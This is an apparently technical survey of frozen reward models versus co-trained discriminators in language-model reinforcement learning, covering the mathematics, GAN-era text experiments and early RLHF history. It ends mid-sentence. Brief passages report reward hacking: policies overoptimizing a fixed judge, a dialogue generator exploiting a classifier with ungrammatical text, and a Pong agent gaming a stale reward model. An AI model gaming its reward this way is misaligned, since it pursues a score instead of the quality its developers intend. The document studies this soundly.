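# Frozen reward models and co-trained discriminators in language model training

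## Fixed and updating judges: how each works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and adjusting the model so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models after the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text, to make answers more helpful, more accurate or closer in style to a set of examples. Sometimes a program can compute the score, as when a unit test checks whether code works. No such program exists for the quality of a summary or a story, so developers train a second model, called the judge, to supply the score. The language model it scores is called the policy.

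The judge can stay fixed while the policy trains, or it can be co-trained, which means that it keeps learning alongside the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses a fixed judge. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then freeze the reward model, or stop updating it, and optimize the policy against it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, use a co-trained judge called a discriminator. This is a classifier that separates the policy's output from reference examples. (GAN papers call the policy the generator.) Training alternates between updating the two models, and each discriminator update uses the policy's latest output.

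A frozen judge gives the policy a fixed function to maximize. Training against it may lead to overoptimization, where the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A co-trained judge gives a nonstationary reward, meaning that the reward function changes during training and the same response can score differently at different times. The function may change whenever the policy gets close to maximizing it, so that the policy has to keep adjusting.

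### From a score to a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every possible next token, samples one, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its token probabilities, written π(y|x), so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The judge takes the finished response and returns a number r(x,y). Training tries to raise the average score

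J(θ) = E[r(x,y)], with y sampled from π,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and E for an average.

In an image GAN, the generator learns from derivatives of the discriminator's output. A slight change in a pixel changes that output slightly, and the chain rule carries the derivative back to the generator's parameters. This does not work directly for text, because one word cannot be changed into another by infinitesimal steps. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) listed this problem among the open research questions for GANs and named three possible ways around it, including REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses that approach, treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward. RLHF has the same problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives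 the discreteness of language as the reason RLHF needs reinforcement learning.

REINFORCE rests on a short derivation. For one prompt, the average score is a sum over all possible responses, J = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y). Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x). This sum has far too many terms to compute, and it is not an average over the policy's own samples, so sampling cannot estimate it either. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show how the identity ∇π = π ∇log π repairs this. Substituting it gives the policy gradient:

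∇J = E[r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)].

The trainer samples some responses, scores them, and adjusts the language model's parameters to make each response more likely in proportion to its score. The score only multiplies the update for each response, so the trainer doesn't have to differentiate through the judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same formula therefore works whether the score comes from a preference model, a unit test or a mathematical verifier. The signal is coarse, because a long response receives only one score and the formula credits every token in it equally.

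In practice, trainers subtract a baseline b(x) from the score, often the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise and makes the update easier to interpret, since responses that score above the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. The widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO use the same basic method, with their own baselines and limits on how much one update can change the model.

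A judge can rank responses perfectly and still train a policy badly, because the policy learns only from the differences between scores, and these can be too small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gradient vanishes when the judge's scores vary little across the responses the policy is likely to produce. As this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. A judge that scores two responses 0.51 and 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0, but the gradient it gives the policy is only one fiftieth as large.

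The derivation also assumed that r does not depend on θ, a condition that *REAL* (2026) states explicitly. A frozen reward model satisfies this condition. A co-trained judge has learned from the policy's earlier samples, so its scores depend on the policy's past behavior. Trainers handle this by treating the judge as constant during each policy update. The resulting gradient is correct for the current judge but does not account for how the judge will change in response to the update.

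### The frozen reward model and its optimum

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to human choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores correspond to an even split among annotators. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% choosing the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss

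−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over the comparisons. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, only differences matter here. Adding 100 to the score of every response leaves the loss exactly as it was, so a reward model's raw score has no meaning except beside another score for the same prompt.

With the reward model frozen, the policy trains on an objective with two terms:

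maximize E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

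This objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average turns it into β E[log(π₀ exp(r/β) / π)]. Now define a new distribution,

π∗(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π∗). The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second part reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π∗. So the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Developers cannot simply compute it, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and they use the policy gradient to climb toward it instead. (Direct Preference Optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the same formula so that preference data can train the policy without a separate reward model.)

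The optimum π∗ depends only on the reference model, the frozen scores and β, which are all known before policy training starts, so the path training takes does not affect it. A real run may still approach π∗ slowly or stop short of it, because the objective is simple as a function of the probabilities but not as a function of a neural network's parameters. Lambert reports that many teams training models to reason have dropped the penalty entirely. As β shrinks toward zero, π∗ puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the judge scored that response too high.

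### The discriminator and its optimum

A discriminator D(y) estimates the probability that a response came from a reference source and not from the policy. The reference source may be people or another model. Write ρ for its distribution over responses, and leave the prompt out of the notation. Goodfellow and colleagues set up a game in which the discriminator raises, and the policy lowers, one and the same quantity:

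V = E[log D(y)] for y from ρ + E[log(1 − D(y))] for y from π.

The first term increases when the discriminator D gives high outputs on reference responses, and the second increases when it gives low outputs on the policy's responses. The policy can affect only the second term, and it lowers V by producing responses that D scores highly.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator follows from one line of calculus. A response y contributes ρ(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y)) to V. Setting the derivative to zero, ρ/D = π/(1 − D), gives

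D∗(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y)).

The discriminator's output is above one half exactly where the policy produces a response less often than the reference source does, and below one half where the policy produces it more often. The output depends on these relative frequencies rather than on quality, so an excellent response scores low if the policy overuses it, and a poor one scores high if the reference source often gives it and the policy rarely does.

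Judges differ in the kind of label they learn from. A quality label records which response is better, whoever produced it, while an origin label records whether a response came from the policy or from the reference source. The same loss function can be used with either kind. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator with the Bradley-Terry loss that reward models use, but always labeled the reference model's response as the chosen one.

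Substituting D∗ into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ and π, which depends only on the policy and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. At the game's solution, the policy therefore reproduces the reference distribution and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, provided that the discriminator attains its optimum after each policy update and that each policy update is small enough. Under those conditions, the policy descends a fixed function, the divergence, even though the scores of individual responses keep changing. Treating the discriminator as a constant during a policy update does not change the gradient, because V is at its maximum with respect to D, where a small change in D has no first-order effect on V.

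The proof in "Generative Adversarial Nets" lets the probabilities vary freely. Real training adjusts the parameters of two neural networks, and bringing the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation. The paper's algorithm instead takes k discriminator steps for each generator step, with k set to 1 in the experiments. The paper warns that the two networks must stay synchronized, because too much generator training between discriminator updates can collapse the generator's output onto a few samples.

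Researchers turn D into a reward in several ways. The game as written gives the policy a reward of −log(1 − D(y)). Goodfellow and colleagues preferred to maximize log D(y), because a discriminator that confidently rejects all of an untrained generator's samples makes log(1 − D) almost flat. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses D(y) directly, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. All three rewards increase with D, so they rank responses in the same order.

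### A worked example with two responses

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. A single number, the probability of A, then describes the whole policy.

Suppose a frozen reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, β is 0.5, and the reference model produces each response half the time. The formula for π∗ gives A a weight of 0.5 × exp(1/0.5) = 3.69 and B a weight of 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.5. The optimal policy therefore produces A with probability 3.69 / (3.69 + 0.5) = 0.88.

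A policy that starts at 50% A improves its objective by moving up to 88%. A policy at 95% improves by moving back, because each step past 88% adds more to the KL penalty than to the reward. The scores stay at 1 for A and 0 for B throughout, including at the optimum, where the marginal reward equals the marginal penalty. Only β can shift the optimum. With β at 1, it is 73% A, which is also the share of annotators who would choose A over B under the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 0.25 it is 98%, and with no penalty it is 100%.

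In the co-trained judge's example, there is no penalty, and the reference source produces A 70% of the time. We assume for now that the discriminator reaches D∗ after every policy update and that D∗ itself is the reward. When the policy produces A and B 50% of the time each, A scores 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 and B scores 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375.

| Policy's probability of A | Score of A | Score of B | Next policy update |
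|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.375 | toward A |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.75 | toward B |

If the policy overshoots to 90%, the ranking reverses. B now scores 0.75, twice its earlier score, because the policy now produces B less often than the reference source does. Neither the responses nor the reference source has changed. At 70%, the two scores are equal, so their variance is zero and the policy gradient vanishes. Training stops there because the signal is gone, whereas under the frozen judge the signal remained and a penalty counteracted it.

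The average score is also a poor gauge of progress in this setting, because it stays near one half as the policy changes. It is 0.479 with the policy at 50%, 0.5 at 70% and 0.469 at 90%. With a frozen judge and no penalty, the average score instead rises steadily as the policy shifts toward A.

If policy updates are small and the discriminator keeps up, the policy settles at 70% A whether it starts above or below that level. But if a trainer fits the discriminator while the policy is at 50% A and then stops updating it, A keeps scoring 0.583 and B 0.375, so the policy moves past 70% toward 100% A. When the trainer next updates the discriminator, A drops to 0.41 and B rises to nearly 1. If the discriminator is then left unchanged again, the policy swings almost entirely to B. After the following update, A scores nearly 1 and B 0.23, and the policy swings back toward A.

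The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows the same behaviour in a small experiment. The reference data formed several clusters, and the generator produced one cluster at a time, moving to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

### Why simultaneous updates can circle

A simpler game shows that training can go wrong without a careless schedule, even when both models take small steps at every turn. Let f(x,y) = xy, where x and y are now single numbers. The policy controls x and tries to lower f, the judge controls y and tries to raise it, and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0.

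*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives this game from a GAN in which both models are linear. In that reading, x is the amount by which the policy's average output falls short of the reference average, and y is the slope of the judge's scoring function. While the policy falls short, the judge's slope increases, which rewards larger outputs and so shrinks the shortfall. But the slope is steepest when the shortfall reaches zero, so the policy overshoots. The slope starts to fall only after that point, and it stays positive for some time.

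Suppose that both models update at the same moment with step size η. The rules are

new x = x − ηy
new y = y + ηx.

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is greater than one for any step size η. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step. The pair takes about 63 steps to circle the equilibrium once and ends about 37% farther out than it began. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* finds that the two models circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance.

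Freezing the judge removes the rotation. With y held constant, f is a straight line in x, and the policy would move down it without end. Adding a penalty of (β/2)x² for moving away from a reference point at zero turns the line into a parabola with its minimum at x = −y/β, and ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size converges there. As in the two-response example, the end point depends on the frozen score and on β.

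Co-trained systems usually alternate updates between the policy and the judge. Gidel and colleagues show that if the judge's update uses the new x instead of the old one, the pair stays within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never converges to it. Alternation thus turns the outward spiral of simultaneous updates into an orbit. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), practitioners had long favoured alternating updates for GANs, even though most of the theory dealt with simultaneous ones. A policy in such an orbit passes repeatedly through good settings without staying in any of them, so it can matter a good deal when the developer stops training.

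Several changes to the updates produce convergence. One is to average the alternating steps, since their running average approaches the equilibrium even though the steps themselves do not. Another is extrapolation, in which each model takes a trial step, then updates from its original position using the gradient at the trial point. In the xy game, each extrapolated update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below one when η is between zero and one.

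Penalizing the judge can also stabilize training. Subtracting (λ/2)y² from the judge's objective makes the slope decay unless the policy's errors sustain it. For λ below 2, simultaneous updates then spiral inward as long as η is smaller than λ. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves a related result for GANs. With a suitable penalty on the discriminator's gradient and a small enough learning rate, both simultaneous and alternating training converge if they start close to an equilibrium. The proof assumes exact gradients, while a language model's policy gradient is a noisy estimate from a limited number of sampled responses.

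## Language GANs, 2017 to 2020: a judge updated throughout training

Researchers trained text generators against co-trained discriminators for several years before RLHF became the standard way to train language models. The first influential system was SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2017, and many later language GANs kept its basic plan. Their designers wanted to correct a weakness of likelihood training, which trains a model to assign high probability to each next word of a human text. Because the model continues human writing during training but its own writing in use, an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and a GAN's generator avoids it by training on its own output.

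### SeqGAN's training loop

SeqGAN's generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time. Its discriminator is a convolutional network that scores only finished sequences. The generator first trains on real text by likelihood until it stops improving. It then produces a set of fake sequences, and the discriminator trains to tell these from real ones. After that the adversarial loop begins:

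1. The generator samples a sequence.
2. For each position in the sequence, the trainer keeps the tokens up to that point and has the generator complete the rest several times. The discriminator scores the completed sequences, and their average score becomes the reward for the token at that position. The last token needs no completions, so its reward is the score of the sequence itself.
3. The trainer updates the generator by policy gradient, using a separate reward for each token.
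4. After a set number of generator updates, the generator produces as many new fakes as there are real examples. The discriminator trains on both for a few epochs (passes through the data), and the loop starts again.

The completions, called rollouts, give a finer signal than one score for the whole sequence. If completions of "The cat sat" score 0.6 on average and completions of "The cat sat the" score 0.2, the fourth word gets a lower reward than the third. Rollouts take a lot of computation, however, because the number of tokens to generate grows with the square of the sequence's length.

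Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. A randomly initialized LSTM, the oracle, produced 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. The same oracle then scored each generator's output by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the output is more probable under the oracle. Likelihood training reached 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. A third generator, trained by policy gradient with BLEU as its reward, reached 8.95. BLEU is a fixed formula that counts short word sequences shared with reference texts. The updated judge therefore gave a better result than the fixed one, although a learned classifier and a counting formula differ in much more than whether they are updated. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the likelihood model's poems and 60% for real ones.

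Adversarial training depended heavily on the generator's pretraining. After only 20 epochs of pretraining, the generator improved slowly and unstably during adversarial training. The discriminator classified its near-random output as fake with high confidence, so almost every token received the same low reward.

### Quality and diversity measured together

The oracle test was flawed because it gave an excellent score to a generator that only repeated one highly probable sequence. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how much this mattered by varying the sampling temperature, which divides the model's raw scores for the next token before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, which usually raises quality and lowers diversity. In their test, a likelihood-trained model scored 9.40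 at temperature 1, worse than SeqGAN. At temperature 0.4, the same model scored 5.50, beating the 6.91 of the best of the four GANs they listed.

They then sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. To give the GANs a fair chance, they built their own version of SeqGAN with improvements from several later papers and ran 300 trials to find good settings, compared with 50 for the likelihood model. At every level of diversity, the likelihood model still produced better text than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning, on both the artificial data and a collection of news sentences. On the news data, for example, LeakGAN had a BLEU score of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU score of 0.51. (Self-BLEU measures overlap among a model's own samples, so lower is more diverse.) The likelihood model at temperature 0.8 was better on both, with 0.32 and 0.41. BLEU is a poor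 guide to whether a sentence makes sense, but measurements with separately trained language models gave the same ranking.

The generator's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Some of the quality gains that earlier papers credited to GANs may therefore have come from an effect similar to lowering the sampling temperature. Caccia and colleagues also found that their best GANs used the smallest learning rate and considerable pretraining, which suggests that adversarial training worked best when it changed the generator only slightly.

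### Training without pretraining

If pretraining confined GANs to the neighborhood of the likelihood solution, removing it might let them find something better. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, tried this with a system called ScratchGAN. They made three main changes to keep an untrained generator from getting stuck:

- **Dense rewards.** A recurrent discriminator scores every prefix of a sentence and gives each token a reward of 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The generator can get credit for a plausible opening even when the full sentence is obviously fake.
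- **Large batches.** Each update averages over 512 or 768 sequences, depending on the dataset, which reduces the noise in the policy gradient.
- **Discriminator regularization.** Dropout, weight decay and layer normalization discourage the discriminator from memorizing the real examples and smooth its signal to the generator.

The main measure was the Fréchet embedding distance, which compares numerical representations of generated and real sentences and is lower when the two sets are more alike. ScratchGAN reached 0.015 on the news data, against 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like system without pretraining. Larger batches contributed most to the improvement. Training was also steady across 50 runs with different random seeds. The distance averaged 0.018 with a spread of 0.0008, and no run diverged or collapsed onto a few outputs.

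Even so, ScratchGAN only roughly matched likelihood training. It did slightly better on the embedding distance, but its perplexity on real news text was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model (perplexity is lower when a model gives real text higher probability). Each measure gave one model an advantage, because likelihood training directly minimizes perplexity, while de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used the embedding distance to choose which version of ScratchGAN to keep.

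### Sampling as the obstacle

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) argued in *ColdGANs* that the problem was exploration, meaning the choice of sequences on which the generator trains. At temperature 1, any token can come from the long tail of unlikely words, and the probability that at least one of 20 tokens does is above 99.96%. Most training samples therefore contain an unlikely word, which the discriminator can learn to detect.

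A discriminator trained on summaries that a fixed generator had sampled at temperature 1 gave similar samples an average probability of 0.23 of being human. When the generator instead picked its most likely token at every step, the discriminator gave the resulting summaries 0.76, almost as high as the 0.79 it gave human summaries. It could barely distinguish these summaries from human ones, though many applications use this kind of output.

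Their remedy was to sample at a low temperature and train both models on those samples. Sampling from a colder distribution q would normally bias the policy gradient, so they weighted each sequence by π/q, the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under q. The average is then unchanged:

E over q of [(π/q) D ∇log π] = E over π of [D ∇log π].

Another version mixed in nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens. Both the generator and the discriminator started from T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, and the discriminator was updated after every epoch. The table gives results for two tasks, writing questions about a passage and summarizing news. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a human reference, and higher scores are better for both.

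| Training method | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| GAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |
| GAN, temperature 0.2 and nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 40.61 |

The ordinary GAN did worse than likelihood training on both tasks, and the cold versions did slightly better. On unconditional news text, cold sampling beat likelihood training along the whole quality-diversity curve. With BART, a pretrained model of 400 million parameters, adversarial training raised scores only slightly, from 22.68 to 23.05 on questions and from 40.90 to 41.12 on summaries. Human judges rated the BART questions more fluent after adversarial training (4.36 out of 5, up from 3.80) but no easier to answer (4.01, down from 4.11).

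### Did language GANs fail because the judge moved?

A common explanation for the poor record of language GANs is that the generator's reward kept changing. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) lists "moving rewards" among the causes, along with vanishing gradients and high variance. If this movement was the main problem, updating the discriminator less often should have made training steadier.

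Yu and colleagues found that when SeqGAN's generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then gave an increasingly misleading signal. Training was stable when the discriminator was updated after every epoch of generator training. ScratchGAN updated its discriminator after every generator step, and none of its 50 runs collapsed. In ColdGANs, the discriminator kept updating in both the failed and the successful versions, and changing only the sampling temperature raised the summarization score by more than four points.

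The ColdGANs comparison is imperfect because the discriminator also learned from colder samples, which may have made its changes less abrupt. Lamprier and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ColdGANs, say the method prevents abrupt changes in the reward but is still very unstable in long runs unless the learning rate follows a carefully designed schedule.

A discriminator that is updated throughout training can also get worse at detecting older samples. Scialom and colleagues found that a discriminator that gave current samples a 0.23 probability of being human gave 0.31 to samples from one epoch earlier. To prevent this forgetting, they drew 1% of the discriminator's training examples from older samples, but this hardly mattered: the score on question generation was 20.55 with the older samples and 20.52 without them. ScratchGAN likewise gained nothing from training against past versions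 of its generator and discriminator. These systems could therefore succeed with a discriminator that kept changing, and forgetting was at most a small part of the problem in those tests, though a frozen discriminator might still have worked better.

### What else differed from RLHF

The failure of early language GANs is weak evidence about co-trained judges in general, because these systems differed from later RLHF in many other ways.

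| | Language GANs, 2017 to 2020 | Later RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Mostly small recurrent networks; 60 to 400 million parameters in ColdGANs | Often billions of parameters |
| Pretraining | Usually on the task's own small dataset, or none | On very large collections of text |
| Policy gradient | Usually plain REINFORCE, often very noisy | Usually PPO or a similar method |
| KL penalty | None in SeqGAN, ScratchGAN or ColdGANs | Standard in the usual form |
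| Judge's task | Often easy: nearly perfect separation of real and generated text | Often hard: choosing between two plausible responses |
| Labels | Origin | Quality |

The experiments are most informative about noisy gradients. ScratchGAN's designers added their changes one at a time while the discriminator kept updating, and larger batches helped most. They thought larger batches also steadied the interaction between the generator and discriminator, so the benefit may not come from lower noise alone. Other researchers avoided the policy gradient. *ARAML* (2019) trains the generator on samples close to the real data, weighted by the discriminator. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) uses the discriminator to guide word choice, then trains the generator on the resulting text by maximum likelihood.

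*Diversity-Promoting GAN* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) gives direct evidence that a discriminator can be too accurate. A SeqGAN-style classifier trained on restaurant and food reviews reached 98.35% accuracy on one dataset and 99.63% on the other, so most generated reviews received a reward near zero. Razin and colleagues later analyzed this problem of too little variance among scores. Xu and colleagues replaced the classifier with a language model that gave graded rewards, and kept updating it during training. On the restaurant reviews, the number of distinct two-word phrases rose from 3,500 with SeqGAN to 22,300, and human evaluators preferred the new system overall to both SeqGAN and likelihood training. Some of the increase in distinct phrases came from scoring individual words, since the generator produced only 7,500 when the new judge scored whole sentences.

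The effects of size and pretraining are harder to separate. The ordinary GAN in *ColdGANs* failed despite starting from a pretrained model, so pretraining alone was not enough, at least with 60 million parameters. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) beat likelihood training on both quality and diversity, but it introduced large pretrained models, PPO and a different type of discriminator together. The larger model in *ColdGANs* gained less over likelihood training than the smaller one did, but it came from a different model family and started from a higher score.

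SeqGAN, ScratchGAN and ColdGANs never tested a KL penalty. A small learning rate after long pretraining has a similar effect, because it keeps the generator near its starting point, and this may be why it worked best for Caccia and colleagues. A theoretical result by Lamprier and colleagues also suggests that an anchor matters. In their method, the new policy in each round is proportional to the old policy multiplied by the discriminator's output:

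new π(y) ∝ old π(y) × D(y).

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty relative to the previous policy, with log D as the reward and β equal to 1. Lamprier and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the reference distribution, even though the discriminator changes in every round, if both models reach their optimum each time. In the earlier example, where the reference source produces response A 70% of the time, a policy that starts at 50% moves to 61%, then 66%, and approaches 70% without overshooting. If the formula leaves out the old policy, training can fail even when the generator already matches the reference distribution, because the discriminator then outputs one half everywhere and a generator that learns from this score alone moves toward producing all sequences equally often. In RLHF, the penalty usually ties the policy to a fixed model instead of the previous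 policy, so it limits the total change as well as the change in each round.

These experiments did not compare origin labels with quality labels either. Discriminators trained on origin labels can work, as they have with large language models since 2025.

### Runs with a frozen judge

The cleanest test would be an otherwise identical run in which the discriminator stops updating. The published ablations of SeqGAN, ScratchGAN and ColdGANs do not include such a run. Caccia and colleagues made their likelihood baseline by turning off adversarial training, which removes the discriminator instead of freezing it.

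The closest comparison from the period is in Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (2018). Their judge was a language model that scored a sentence by its probability. They trained one version on real sentences and then fixed it, while the other kept training and learned to give the generator's sentences low probability. One task was to decipher text in which a code had replaced between 20% and 100% of the words. The fixed judge led to better BLEU scores at 60% (74.1 against 71.8) and 100% (49.3 against 44.2), and the scores were within one point of each other at the other three levels. The researchers also found training with the fixed judge more stable.

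This result favors freezing, but it does not carry over easily to SeqGAN. The generator here learned through a continuous approximation of word choice, which let derivatives pass from the judge to the generator, and it also had to reconstruct its input. The judge was a language model, while SeqGAN's is a classifier. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of real sentences lowers that of everything else. A classifier's scores have no such constraint and can be badly wrong on text unlike its training examples.

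Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, show what can happen when a generator trains against a fixed classifier. They trained a dialogue generator by policy gradient against a discriminator that stayed fixed until the generator fooled it often enough or reached a step limit. The discriminator then trained on the new examples. In early rounds, the generator found ungrammatical text that scored well. When asked why anything exists, it gave a reply that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother." The replies became more humanlike over about 30 rounds, as the discriminator trained on examples from every earlier round and the generator restarted from its original state each time. When Gao and colleagues instead used only the latest examples and let the generator continue from its previous state, as in an ordinary GAN, the discriminator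 became worse at detecting earlier tricks, and its accuracy on some of them fell below 50%. Freezing SeqGAN's discriminator would have kept the reward function fixed, but the generator could then have exploited the discriminator's errors unless something kept it close to text that the discriminator could judge accurately.

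## OpenAI, 2017 to 2020: how the reward model came to be frozen

RLHF began with a reward model that kept learning from human comparisons throughout the training run. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach simulated robots to move and agents to play Atari games. By 2020, OpenAI had applied the method to language models and begun to freeze the reward model during policy training.

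### A reward model that learned during training

The system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicted.
2. The system selected pairs of video clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry model on the total reward of each clip.

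On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed behavior from a randomly initialized policy. The rest showed the policy in training, and the rate of these comparisons halved over the first 2 million time steps. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and saved some labels for behavior that appeared later. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of new behavior carried enough weight.

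Christiano and colleagues expected the changing reward to cause trouble, which was part of why they chose policy gradient methods. These methods had already worked with a changing reward in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), where the policy trains against a co-trained discriminator. For the robots, they used TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on this limit to preserve exploration. When the reward changes, the policy may not explore enough to find the behavior that is now rewarded, so they also adjusted the entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied.

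In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning and did not train the reward model any further. The agent performed poorly. The policy moved into situations that the early labels did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning and not only before it.

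This ablation comes close to the frozen run that the language GAN papers lacked. However, the frozen reward model was trained only on labels of early behavior, so the two versions differed in their labels as well as in whether the reward model was updated. A cleaner test would freeze the reward model from the end of a successful run and train a new policy against it. If that worked, it would show that missing labels caused the failure in Pong and that the reward model did not need to change during training.

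### Old rewards in stored experience

Policy gradient methods use each batch of behavior for a few updates at most and then discard it, so the current reward model has scored nearly everything they learn from. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times, so they need less new behavior. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent based on DQN, an off-policy method, against a learned reward in nine games.

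Stored experience causes a problem when the reward model changes. Each stored step contains a situation, an action, the next situation and a reward r. The algorithm uses it to train a function Q, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action, toward the target

r + γV(next situation),

where V is the estimated value of the next situation and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose an early reward model gave a step 0.9 and the current one would give it 0.1. Whenever the algorithm draws that step from the buffer, its target is too high by 0.8. The algorithm also computes V from Q, so the error spreads to the steps that lead there.

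*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) fixed this by using the reward model to recompute every stored reward after each of its updates, which requires no further human work. This relabeling significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged walker, averaged over ten runs. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, the full method performed as well on three locomotion tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

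A language model trained with PPO largely avoids the problem because it writes new responses for each batch and the current reward model scores them. PPO's estimate of the expected score still takes some time to adjust after the reward model changes.

### Online and offline labels for GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). Labelers chose the best of four responses to each prompt. Training included a KL penalty.

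The main summarization runs used online collection, in which people labeled the current policy's responses while it trained. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to prevent distribution shift, where a reward model fitted to the original model's responses has to score very different ones from the trained policy. Their system set a target for the number of labels it should have before the policy wrote its nth response:

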